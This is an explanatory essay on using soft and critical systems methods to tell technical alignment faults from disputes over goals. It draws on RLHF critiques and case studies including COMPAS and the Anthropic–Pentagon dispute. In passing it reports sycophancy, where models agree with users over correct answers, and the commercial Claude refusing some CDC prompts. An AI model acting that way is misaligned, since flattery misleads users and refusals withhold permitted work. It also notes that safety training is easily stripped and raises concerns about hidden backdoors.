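# Soft and critical systems methods for diagnosing AI alignment problems

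## What these methods are and why alignment might need them

Soft systems methodology and critical systems heuristics are procedures from management science for situations in which people disagree about what the problem is. Peter Checkland developed the first in the 1970s, and Werner Ulrich published the second in 1983. Both worked on organisations and public planning. Applying their methods to AI is a newer idea, which arises because anyone who investigates a misbehaving AI system has to ask whether the fault is in the system or whether people disagree about what it should do.

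The right response to an alignment failure depends on whether the people concerned agree on what the model should do. If they agree and the model misses the target, engineers can retrain it and test whether it now meets the target. If they want different things, retraining brings the system closer to one party's wishes and further from another's, and calling the result a fix hides the choice of whose wishes to favour. A single failure can also have several causes at once, in the model, in the procedures around it and in the relations between the people concerned.

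### Aligned with whom?

Alignment means getting an AI system to behave as intended, but much of the technical literature doesn't specify whose intentions count. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, reviewed several published definitions and found phrases such as "human interests" and "what we want", with no indication of which humans or who "we" are. They proposed the term direct alignment for a system that pursues goals consistent with its operator's, regardless of the effects on anyone else. They used social alignment for a system whose goals fit the broader goals of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of externalities, the economic term for uncompensated effects on people who have not agreed to them.

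In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, Ted writes a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the training data because he wants no racial bias. The program picks up stand-ins for race, such as names, addresses and colleges, and its decisions are still biased, so Ted has failed by his own standard. In another example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and carries on. The model does what he wants but harms other people, so the failure is one of social alignment. In a second version of this example, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation. The same model with the same effects is now a failure of direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. An investigator couldn't distinguish the two versions from the code or the logs, and would have to find out what Mark wanted.

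Direct alignment can fail at three points. Operators may not know their own goals, they may fail to convey them, or the system may not turn them into the right actions. For example, a user fails to convey a goal when they tell a phone assistant to "call Jon" at eleven at night, meaning a brother listed as Jonathan, and it calls their boss. In all three cases, someone can at least say that the result is not what they meant.

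Society has no such spokesman, and voting does not reliably supply one. Suppose three people rank three policies for a chatbot that receives questions about drug doses: answer in full, answer with a warning, or refuse. The first person prefers them in that order. The second prefers the warning, then refusal, then the full answer. The third prefers refusal, then the full answer, then the warning, because they think a warning nobody reads is worse than a plain answer. In pairwise votes, the full answer beats the warning, the warning beats refusal, and refusal beats the full answer, each by two to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. Condorcet noticed this pattern in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few mild conditions, no rule for combining preferences avoids this kind of problem unless it lets one person dictate the result.

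Korinek and Balwit conclude that society has at best a partial ordering of the options. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. A socially aligned system respects the rankings people generally agree on. Sometimes people also agree that operators should be free to choose, as when firms compete and one takes customers from another. Where neither kind of agreement exists, any choice will be contentious, and they look to governance through norms, laws, markets and the architecture of the technology. These tools suit a regulator or legislature better than a team dealing with one troubled system and several unhappy parties.

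### What training on human feedback can settle

Developers have pursued alignment largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes as the foundational technique of the current era, used at all the leading labs. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. People, often crowdworkers, then rank several of its answers to a prompt by some criterion, such as helpfulness. A second model, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict how highly people would rate a given answer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The method is attractive because developers can use the rankings instead of writing a formal definition of "helpful". In a cheaper variant, another AI model does the ranking.

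Researchers at Anthropic gave the technique its best-known target. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) "pragmatically" defined an aligned assistant as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers did not try to define helpfulness or harmlessness any further, writing that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit".

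Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, take that sentence as evidence that training on feedback cannot settle what "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" should mean. They argue that no single set of values is both uncontroversial and detailed enough to train on, and that data workers have a reason to submit the ratings they think their mostly American or Western employers want. Recruiting raters from more countries would therefore not be enough. Kreuter, in the almost identically titled *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, treats the rating task as a survey and makes the related point that the preferences it produces are neither free-form nor pluralistic.

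Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflict. An assistant that helped with everything would help with harmful requests, while one that avoided all possible harm might refuse to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Someone has to decide how to balance the two, and it is hard to tell from a large set of rankings who did. Even the answer that raters rank as less harmful may be unacceptable. Raters also judge isolated examples, whereas many harms appear only once a system is in use among particular people and institutions. Honesty is difficult too, because models tend to agree with the user, a problem known as sycophancy. Raters sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, and the reward models that learn from them sometimes score it higher, so training for approval can make a model less truthful.

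Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues do not deny that feedback has improved the performance of language models, but they want AI to be treated as a sociotechnical system, meaning the technology together with the people, rules and organisations that shape how it works. Developers would then design institutions and decision processes along with the model, and the people it affects would help decide what counts as safe. Some of the paper's supporting claims are weaker than its main one. The assertion that language models cannot reason is harder to defend now than when the paper was written, and the advice to stop building very large general-purpose models goes well beyond what the argument about values supports. The paper is a conceptual critique with no new data. It gives good reason to think that ratings cannot settle a dispute over meanings, but it does not show how many actual failures come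 from such disputes.

An engineer can fairly reply that technical faults remain faults whatever people agree on. Ted's screening program is broken even if no applicant complains. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite a study of sycophancy in which models did much worse at simple arithmetic once a user had stated that 1 + 1 = 956446, and nobody wants wrong sums. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes that attackers can remove safety training fairly easily, for instance by training the model a little further or by pruning some of its neurons. That is a defect under almost any view of what the safety training should contain. In such cases, a long inquiry into everyone's point of view would mostly delay the repair.

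*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is compatible with both positions. It divides the technique's known problems into tractable ones, which better feedback training could solve, and fundamental ones, which need something else. One of the fundamental problems is whose values a system encodes when members of a society differ. Many of the others are ordinary difficulties of machine learning.

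Developers therefore need a way to tell which sort of problem they have. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy. Under normative uncertainty, a standard exists but the system has not yet learned it. Under normative indeterminacy, there is no prior standard or consensus to learn, and the specification stays incomplete until people work one out. A rough test is whether more evidence about what people want would settle the matter. It would for the sums, but probably not for an answer on abortion, because a larger sample of ratings would only measure the split more precisely. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to open channels through which stakeholders can object, and to treat dissent as evidence that the specification needs changing.

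These papers have authors in common. Dobbe is also an author of the 2025 critique, and Gilbert is also an author of the 2023 survey of open problems, so agreement among the papers should count for rather less than agreement among three separate groups.

### Hard systems engineering, and why Checkland's group left it

Management science ran into a similar difficulty half a century earlier. Checkland's *Soft Systems Methodology*, the summary of a talk looking back over thirty years, describes systems engineering as a systematic appraisal of alternative means to achieve "objectives taken as given". His group started from the Bell Telephone Company's version, in which the engineer names a system, defines its objectives, and then applies techniques to make the system meet them. Checkland came to call this "hard" systems thinking, and he included classic operational research, which uses mathematical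 models to improve decisions. Adjusting a language model to raise its score from a fixed reward model has the same form.

Checkland's own experience gave him reason to doubt that the approach would work for management. According to The OR Society's *Emeritus Professor Peter Checkland, Honorary Fellow* (2026), he spent fifteen years at ICI Fibres, a chemical manufacturer, and rose to manage a research group of about a hundred people. He found management science useful for recurring situations but much less useful for the many-sided ones involved in running such a group. In 1969 he joined Gwilym Jenkins, who was building up systems engineering at Lancaster University, and began a thirty-year programme of action research. In action research, investigators first declare the ideas they will use to make sense of a situation, then take part in it as they study it. At Lancaster, mature master's students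 and their supervisors worked on organisations' real problems in five-month projects.

Systems engineering did badly in these projects. *Soft Systems Methodology* (Checkland and Poulter, 2010) calls it "poverty-stricken" in the face of human situations. One of Checkland's cases was Concorde, the Anglo-French supersonic airliner. According to *Peter Checkland*, a profile by the consultancy Vanguard Method, he asked the textbook questions about what the system was and what its objectives were, and these kept him from seeing more than an engineering project. Concorde was also an agreement between two governments, and Checkland's lecture slides, *Researching Real Life*, show London and Paris signing a treaty as well as two manufacturers building an aeroplane. The slides also include a crisis task force for a nose hinge that does not work. The hard approach was presumably adequate for that problem,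 since the hinge's purpose was not in dispute.

The remedy was to bring in worldviews, the assumptions that make a particular purpose seem sensible to someone. A prison can be seen as a system for punishment, for re-education, for protecting society or, as Checkland's slides also suggest, for training criminals. Hard systems thinkers assume the prison is a system and look for its objective. Checkland's group stopped doing this and instead built a separate model for each purpose. They knew that no actual prison matched any of the models, and used the differences to start a discussion. The word "system" came to describe the process of studying something rather than the thing itself. Checkland and Poulter admit that many people find this change very hard to grasp, since people so often talk about "the prison system" and "the education system".

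They looked for an accommodation and did not expect the discussion to end in consensus. An accommodation is an arrangement that the parties can live with although they still disagree. Finding one is a more modest aim than finding society's true preferences, and Arrow's theorem does not rule it out.

This history calls for some caution because it comes mainly from the people who developed the replacement. In action research, investigators cannot rerun the same situation with the other method. Checkland and Poulter ask only that outsiders be able to "recover" what the investigators did and how they reached their conclusions, and they concede that this is a weaker standard than the repeatability of an experiment. Reisman and Oral (2005), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, quote Checkland on the dramatic failure of classic systems engineering. They accept this criticism of what they call neoclassical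 operational research, a specialised discipline that ranks theory above application. This implies that the criticism applies less to the older, more practical kind of operational research.

### Wicked problems and the methods that followed

Others in operational research were having the same trouble. In a 1967 editorial, C. West Churchman popularized Horst Rittel's idea of the wicked problem. Mingers and Rosenhead (2011), in *Introduction to the Special Issue*, reproduce the definition of a wicked problem as a social problem that is ill formulated, with confusing information, many clients and decision-makers whose values conflict, and confusing ramifications throughout the wider system. Since its beginnings in the Second World War, operational research had built one model of the relevant factors and used it to find a better decision. With a wicked problem there is no one model to build, because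 each party sees a different part of the situation, or sees the same part differently. People had to agree on the problem before the mathematics could begin, and the textbooks offered little beyond platitudes on how to reach that agreement.

Problem structuring methods developed to fill the gap, at first independently of one another. They help a group with differing views agree on what to work on before anyone tries to solve it. Soft systems methodology is one of these methods. Another is strategic options development and analysis, which Colin Eden began in the 1970s. A facilitator interviews people separately, maps each person's beliefs about causes, and merges the maps for the group to debate in a workshop. In the strategic choice approach, which is for planning under uncertainty, a group commits to some decisions now and sets out what it must learn before making the others. All of these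 methods use models made of ordinary language and diagrams, so that people without mathematical training can challenge the models.

*What's the Problem?*, a 1996 introduction to these methods, says that a group using them will end with one of two results. The first is a well-defined project that the group can hand to analysts who use traditional techniques. The second is a clearer view of the situation that lets those responsible agree on a course of action. For an AI system, the first result would mean going back to the engineers with a target that the parties have accepted. Mingers and Rosenhead likewise see soft and mathematical methods as complementary. They remark that soft methods could not schedule an oil refinery, and that dynamic programming, a standard optimisation technique, could not get a group of disparate stakeholders to agree on where to start.

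They also report that in 2011 the methods were taught and used in Britain and many other countries but were almost absent from teaching and journals in the United States. Since most of the large AI developers are American, this may partly explain why the alignment literature has borrowed so little from these methods, though that is a guess.

Three names from this tradition matter most for alignment:

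- **Soft systems methodology** came out of the Lancaster programme in the 1970s, and Checkland set it out at book length in *Systems Thinking, Systems Practice* (1981). Its users build models of purposeful activity, each from a stated worldview, and compare them with the real situation in search of changes that are both desirable and feasible for the people there. Checkland died on 17 May 2026, aged 95.
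- **Critical systems heuristics** is Ulrich's method, from *Critical Heuristics of Social Planning* (1983). It consists of twelve questions about who and what a plan counts in or leaves out. They bring into the open its boundary judgements, the often unstated decisions about which facts, values and people are relevant, and they set those involved in a decision beside those affected by it.
- **Critical systems thinking** is a wider school that took shape in the 1980s, largely at the University of Hull, around Michael C. Jackson, Paul Keys and Robert Flood. Its members held that each existing systems method suits only some situations, and they paid more attention than their predecessors to power and to people whom a design puts at a disadvantage. Three books in 1991 made the school's name, one of them a first attempt to show how practitioners could combine hard and soft methods in a single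 piece of work.

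## Recognising the need: four cases where a technical framing missed a conflict

Problem structuring methods take time, so a team needs a way to tell when a situation calls for one. In each of the four cases below, capable people stated a technical problem and worked on it, then found that other people wanted something different. Only the most recent case involves a large language model. The others involve simpler systems, an optimisation program and two statistical risk scores, but journalists and researchers have documented the arguments around them unusually well.

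### Boston's school start times

In 2017, Boston Public Schools wanted to spend less on buses and to let teenagers start school later. The two aims are connected because one bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times. The district held an open competition on bus routes and start times. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team of Professor Dimitris Bertsimas and doctoral students Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin won both phases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019).

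The three researchers later described their method in *Optimizing Schools' Start Time and Bus Routes* (2019). The program gives each school one start time and adds up two kinds of penalty. The first depends on each school's own start time and can penalise a schedule in which a high school opens too early. The second depends on pairs of schools, since neighbouring schools with the same start time cannot share a bus. The program then changes the schedule piece by piece, looking for a lower total. Someone has to choose the weights, which determine how much an early start for a teenager matters relative to an early start for a small child or the price of another bus.

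Campus Safety's *Boston Public Schools to Change Start Times in 2018* reported that Superintendent Tommy Chang expected up to 80% of high schools could start after 8 a.m., and that he said the community had asked for this. The program did well by that standard, producing a schedule that would raise the share of high-school students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94%. Boston.com's *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017) reported that this would require changing the start times of 84% of the district's 125 schools.

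Boston Public Schools released the schedule on a Thursday in December. The Henderson School in Dorchester would open at 7:15 instead of 8:30, and WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) described the effect on the family of a three-year-old in its pre-kindergarten class. By Monday morning, the protesters' petition had more than 5,300 signatures, according to adamg's *Angry elementary-school parents to descend on School Committee meeting en masse* (2017) on the local news site Universal Hub. Hundreds of parents packed a School Committee meeting that week. One of them told officials, "Your algorithm does not value our kids," a remark that the parents' group QUEST collected with other objections.

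Some objections were practical. One mother said she would struggle to find a job that fitted the new pick-up time. Other objections were about fairness. The district had defended the plan partly on grounds of equity, but a statement on QUEST's site called it racially inequitable and likely to harm families of colour. In the Boston Teachers Union's *BPS start time process showed little respect for parents students*, the Boston Education Justice Alliance asked the district to start again from another value, respect for students and families.

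Chang withdrew the plan on 22 December, about two weeks after releasing it. He said it had disrupted family schedules more than officials intended, according to WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times*. The district, which critics had accused of neglecting equity, promised a new schedule "grounded in equity".

Officials had an early sign that the goal was in dispute. A year before the protests, their own survey had found parents with opposing preferences at every school, so no schedule could satisfy all the parents at any of them. The claim that "the community" had asked for later starts was true of only part of it.

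### The COMPAS risk score

COMPAS is software that American courts and probation services use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Staff enter questionnaire answers and details of the defendant's criminal record, and the software returns a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a prediction problem. The technical aim was a score that predicted well and meant the same thing for defendants of different races.

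In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. They counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk. About six in ten people with such scores were arrested again, so the scores had some predictive value. But the error rates differed by race. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of black defendants as lower risk.

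Northpointe's researchers, William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan, replied two months later that ProPublica had used the wrong test. They found that among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, which is fairly close. Statisticians call equality on this measure predictive parity. It is related to calibration, which requires that people with any given score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. A judge can interpret a calibrated score without knowing the defendant's race.

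Both sets of figures were right and came from the same data. To see how this is possible, suppose two groups have 100 people each, and police will rearrest 60 people in group A but only 30 in group B. The groups' base rates are then 60% and 30%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged and arrested again | 48 | 24 |
| Flagged but not arrested again | 12 | 6 |
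| Share of flagged people arrested again | 48 of 60 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Share of rearrested people the score missed | 12 of 60 (20%) | 6 of 30 (20%) |
| Share of people with no new arrest whom the score flagged | 12 of 40 (30%) | 6 of 70 (9%) |

In both groups, 80% of flagged people are arrested again, and the score misses the same share of people who are arrested again. Yet people who are not arrested again are more than three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Suppose the developer evens this out by flagging 21 of the 70 people in group B who are not arrested again, which matches group A's rate of 30%. Only 24 of the 45 flags in group B, or 53%, would then be correct, compared with 80% in group A.

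Alexandra Chouldechova put the constraint into an equation in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let *p* be a group's base rate, *PPV* the share of flagged people who reoffend, *FNR* the share of reoffenders the score misses, and *FPR* the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Then

*FPR* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *PPV*) / *PPV*] × (1 − *FNR*).

If two groups have different values of *p* but the same *PPV* and *FNR*, their *FPR* must differ, unless the score produces no false alarms. A developer can equalise both *FPR* and *PPV*, but only by missing a larger share of reoffenders in one group than in the other. In ProPublica's data, the base rate, *p*, was about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores with many levels in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk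 Scores* (2016).

Whoever chooses a measure of fairness also chooses who is harmed by the score's mistakes. A defendant who does not intend to reoffend has reason to care most about false alarms. Judges want a score that means the same thing for everyone, and a future victim would care most about the reoffenders the score misses.

ProPublica and Northpointe never settled their argument, and courts kept using the score. In July 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing if they received written warnings about its limits, including the concern that such scores might treat minority offenders unfairly. The court ruled on the defendant's right to due process and did not choose between the two sides' measures of fairness.

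In August 2014, Eric Holder, then the US attorney general, warned against sentencing people based on factors such as education or neighbourhood. He argued that punishment should depend on the crime and the defendant's own record. A more accurate score would not have met that objection, and might have made matters worse if neighbourhood predicted rearrest well.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to avoid this kind of failure. According to Trouw's *The story behind Amsterdam's abandoned efforts to use AI*, biased algorithms had already led Dutch authorities to treat innocent people as benefit cheats, and the city wanted an efficient, open and fair model. The Dutch newspaper investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, and the three published their findings in 2025.

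The Smart Check model was meant to take over a first screening in which municipal staff checked welfare applications for mistakes by hand and passed the worrying ones to an investigator. It used 15 characteristics of an application to decide whether it deserved investigation. The city chose an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic, so that staff can see what raised a score. The city left out nationality and other sensitive attributes. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and an ethical guide.

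When the team tested an early version, it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training data to weaken the association between background and problems. Past applications in which investigators had found problems now counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western background and for more if the applicant had a Western background. In the team's tests, this largely removed the difference, and the city went ahead with a pilot on live applications.

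The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project since its members first heard of it in 2021. City staff met them several times and responded by using fewer variables and removing age, but the members still opposed the project. MIT Technology Review's account, republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, reports that the council argued in a March 2022 letter that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. The council wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so putting everyone through an algorithm was disproportionate. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate also consulted by the city, likewise thought that technical changes could not remove the risk to recipients' rights. Paul de Koning, who worked on the project for the city, saw Smart Check as progress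 towards a fairer and more transparent system.

During the pilot, which ran for about three months in 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than the staff at finding applications worth investigating, and it did not reduce the number of people under investigation, one of the reasons for building it. The city shelved the model, and its entry in the register gives September 2023 as the end date.

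The council's letter was the clearest early sign of conflict in any of the four cases. It arrived a year before the pilot, from people the city had invited to comment, after the city had accepted several of their suggestions. They asked for the project to end, and measuring bias could not have resolved that disagreement.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic has supplied its language model, Claude, to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for the Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. When the department asked in autumn 2025 for a contract permitting "all lawful uses", Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

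Both parties then put much of their case in technical terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to the department that the company had based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He thought Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, warned in a four-page memorandum in March 2026 that Anthropic could disable the model or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also mentioned hidden backdoors, and "drift" as Anthropic added new data.

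Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California examined these claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot reach, alter or switch off a model once the department has it. A deployed model stays the same until someone replaces it with a newly trained one, which cloud providers and the department test before approving. Anthropic also cannot see the department's prompts, and its two prohibitions existed only in the contract. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. According to Judge Lin, trust was the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic.

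The parties disagreed about what Anthropic's influence over Claude was for. Anthropic saw it as a safeguard against uses that the model could not handle or that the company thought would damage democracy. Defense officials saw it as a way for a private company to keep a hold over military decisions. Interpretations of a meeting in December 2025 show the difference. By Michael's account, the company's leaders said the department would have to call in real time to get authorisation for any exception to one of Anthropic's prohibitions. In his memorandum, he called this "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin described it as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction beyond its usage policies.

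On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused the new terms, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and his department formalised the designation in early March under two different laws. Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
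|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Northern District of California | Granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 supply chain law while the case continued |
| 27 August | Northern District of California | Found the designation under section 3252 unlawful, and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech |
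| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one |

The courts differed partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) read the 2018 law as covering the risk that anyone may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, whatever their motive. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

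Katsas also responded to the evidence that Anthropic has no remote switch. He reasoned that the department will need newer versions of Claude, and Anthropic shapes each of them in training. On this reading, ordinary alignment work is a source of risk to the customer. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

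The judges also disagreed about motive. Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, but the D.C. Circuit's majority held that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Samuel Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that its past decisions made a rehearing likely.

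Well before Michael wrote about backdoors, the department had shown that it wanted to settle who decides how AI is used. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, whichever model it covered. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. By the company's undisputed account, he did not say the model was unsafe or insecure.

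### Would more technical work have been enough?

A conflict over goals is easy to find in a project that has already collapsed, so for each case we need to check whether better engineering would have saved the project.

Boston might have got further with a better program. The team could have added a penalty for moving a school far from its existing start time, so that fewer families faced a change of an hour or more. This would have dealt with the reason Chang gave for withdrawing the plan, but it would not have removed the trade-off. With a limited number of buses, later starts for many teenagers mean earlier starts for some younger children. More buses would have eased the problem, but whether to pay for them is a budget decision.

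The routing half of the same project is a useful comparison. The MIT team's routing program helped the district cut its bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017, according to *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies*, and the district used it again the following year. The researchers, client and mathematical approach were the same as for the start times. The main difference was that the routing changes required much less of families. The School Committee also approved a list of measurable objectives for future start times, according to INFORMS's *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*. The list makes the priorities public, but parents may still disagree with them.

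More accurate prediction would have reduced the number of errors COMPAS made, and perfect prediction would have ended the conflict between the fairness measures, but nobody has come close to predicting rearrest perfectly. Better data could have helped in another way, because arrests are an imperfect record of crime. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates reflects policing. Correcting for this might change the size of the trade-off, but as long as some difference in base rates remained, someone would still have to choose a measure.

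Amsterdam is a weaker example of a missed conflict than it first appears. The city abandoned Smart Check because it performed poorly, and would probably have done so even if every welfare recipient had supported it. The dispute over goals was real, but it would have mattered more if the pilot had succeeded, because the city would then have had a working model that its advisory council still wanted abandoned.

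In the Anthropic case, technical evidence refuted the claim that the company could interfere with a deployed model, and Judge Lin relied on that evidence. Better tools for inspecting a new model might also reassure a customer who fears that training has hidden something in it. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, and further testing could weaken that part. But a more capable model would strengthen his worry that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing laws.

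Anthropic and the government resolved a purely technical problem without much trouble in 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Both sides wanted the agency to be able to do its work, so Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement, and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Months later, Anthropic and the government could not agree on two clauses of a contract.

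Consultation did not prevent any of this. Boston surveyed parents, learned that they disagreed, and optimised anyway. Amsterdam went much further, consulting the council repeatedly and acting on several of its suggestions, but it never offered the members a say in whether to build the model. Sidewalk Toronto, a plan for a data-rich waterfront district, also faced lasting opposition despite extensive consultation. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study of attitudes to welfare algorithms such as Smart Check, in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change the basic opposition of those affected. It recommends that vulnerable groups take part in development. Amsterdam's experience suggests that this helps only if they join before anyone has decided whether to proceed. The city had already made that boundary judgement when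 it consulted the council.

### Signs that a dispute is about ends

The signs below come from four disputes that became public because they went badly. Nobody has counted how often the same signs appear in projects that turn out well, so they do not prove that a disagreement exists, but they are a reason to check for one before spending more on the model.

- Critics still want the project stopped after the developers have made the changes they asked for.
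- Both sides accept the same figures and disagree about which of them matters.
- An improvement for one group makes another worse off, and nobody with the authority to do so has said how to weigh the two.
- An objection would remain, or grow stronger, if the system worked perfectly.
- The argument has moved from what the system does to who may decide, and words such as "trust", "respect" and "veto" have replaced talk of errors.
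- Officials say that "the community" or "the user" wants something, although their own survey found people divided.

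## Sorting a failure into technical, procedural and human-relational causes

A team that finds a dispute about ends often also finds a badly chosen training signal, or a warning that nobody with authority acted on. Each of these problems needs different people to deal with it. One way to separate them is to sort their causes into three dimensions. The technical dimension is what the model, data, training and tests do. The procedural dimension is the roles, rules and decision steps by which people build, release and correct the system. The human-relational dimension is the interests, trust, power and meanings that connect the people concerned.

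These three headings provisionally combine two older schemes from management science. Neither scheme uses exactly these headings, and the two classify different things.

### Where the three dimensions come from

Harold Linstone worked in industry for more than twenty years before teaching systems science, and he had seen executives base decisions on much more than their analysts' reports. In the late 1970s he developed an approach with three perspectives. *Multiple Perspectives* (Linstone, 1989) describes it in detail. People with a technical perspective build models, gather data and look for the best solution. People with an organisational perspective ask whether something needs doing and who should do it. They bargain, follow standard procedures and accept the first workable answer. A personal perspective reflects one individual's intuition, ambitions and fear of change. A single situation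 usually involves several organisational and personal perspectives, because departments and individuals each have their own.

Linstone gives the example of the Bonneville Power Administration, an electricity agency in the American Northwest that expected a serious shortage. One head of the agency saw the shortage as a technical problem, the next as a political problem, and the third as a business problem. Linstone firmly separates the perspective people take from the thing they are looking at. An analyst can take a technical view of an organisation's decision, and a person can take a personal view of a machine.

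Mingers and Brocklesby (1997), in *Multimethodology*, asked instead how to combine several methods in one project. Their scheme, which draws on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, divides the situation itself into material, social and personal worlds. Brocklesby explains in *Mixing Methods in Systems Practice* that the material world consists of physical structures and processes that exist independently of human activity. The social world consists of shared meanings and practices, including power, and the personal world of one individual's thoughts and emotions. He adds that problems in organisations always involve all three, although a single project rarely deals with them all.

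The schemes also classify power differently. Linstone lists power and influence among the goals of the personal perspective, while Mingers and Brocklesby treat power as a feature of the social world. The synthesis puts power in the human-relational dimension, because who can overrule whom affects whether the parties trust one another, but it puts the written rules about overruling in the procedural dimension. This division is for convenience, and people can reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

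| Dimension | Nearest match in Linstone | Nearest match in Mingers and Brocklesby |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | What a technical perspective picks out best | Material world |
| Procedural | Organisational perspective, especially standard procedures | Practices in the social world |
| Human-relational | Personal perspective, with the loyalties and bargaining of the organisational one | Personal world, with power and shared meanings from the social one |

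The match is least close in the first row. A reward model belongs to the material world because it is a file of numbers on a server, but those numbers summarise what people said they preferred.

### Questions for each dimension

Mingers and Brocklesby crossed their three worlds with four stages of a project (appreciation, analysis, assessment and action) to make a grid of twelve cells. *A Multi-Methodological Conceptual Framework to Explore Systemic Interventions* (Paucar-Cáceres and Abuabara, 2024) reproduces the grid in adapted form. Investigators survey the situation in the appreciation stage and look for its causes in the analysis stage. The last two stages concern what to do about it, so a diagnosis mainly needs the cells for appreciation and analysis. The questions below rework those cells for an AI system.

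For the technical dimension:

- What did the system do, on which inputs, and can someone reproduce it?
- What changed in the model, data, instructions or training signals before the behaviour appeared?
- Which training signal could have rewarded the behaviour?
- Did any test measure this behaviour, and would a bad result have been visible?

For the procedural dimension:

- Who could approve, delay or reverse the release, and what evidence did they see?
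- Did anyone notice the problem beforehand, and what happened to their warning?
- Which results would have blocked the release under the rules in force?
- How did people outside the team learn of the change, and how could they object to it?

For the human-relational dimension:

- Who dislikes the behaviour, and who is content with it?
- What does each party mean by words such as "helpful" or "safe"?
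- What have people come to rely on, and what would a repair take away from them?
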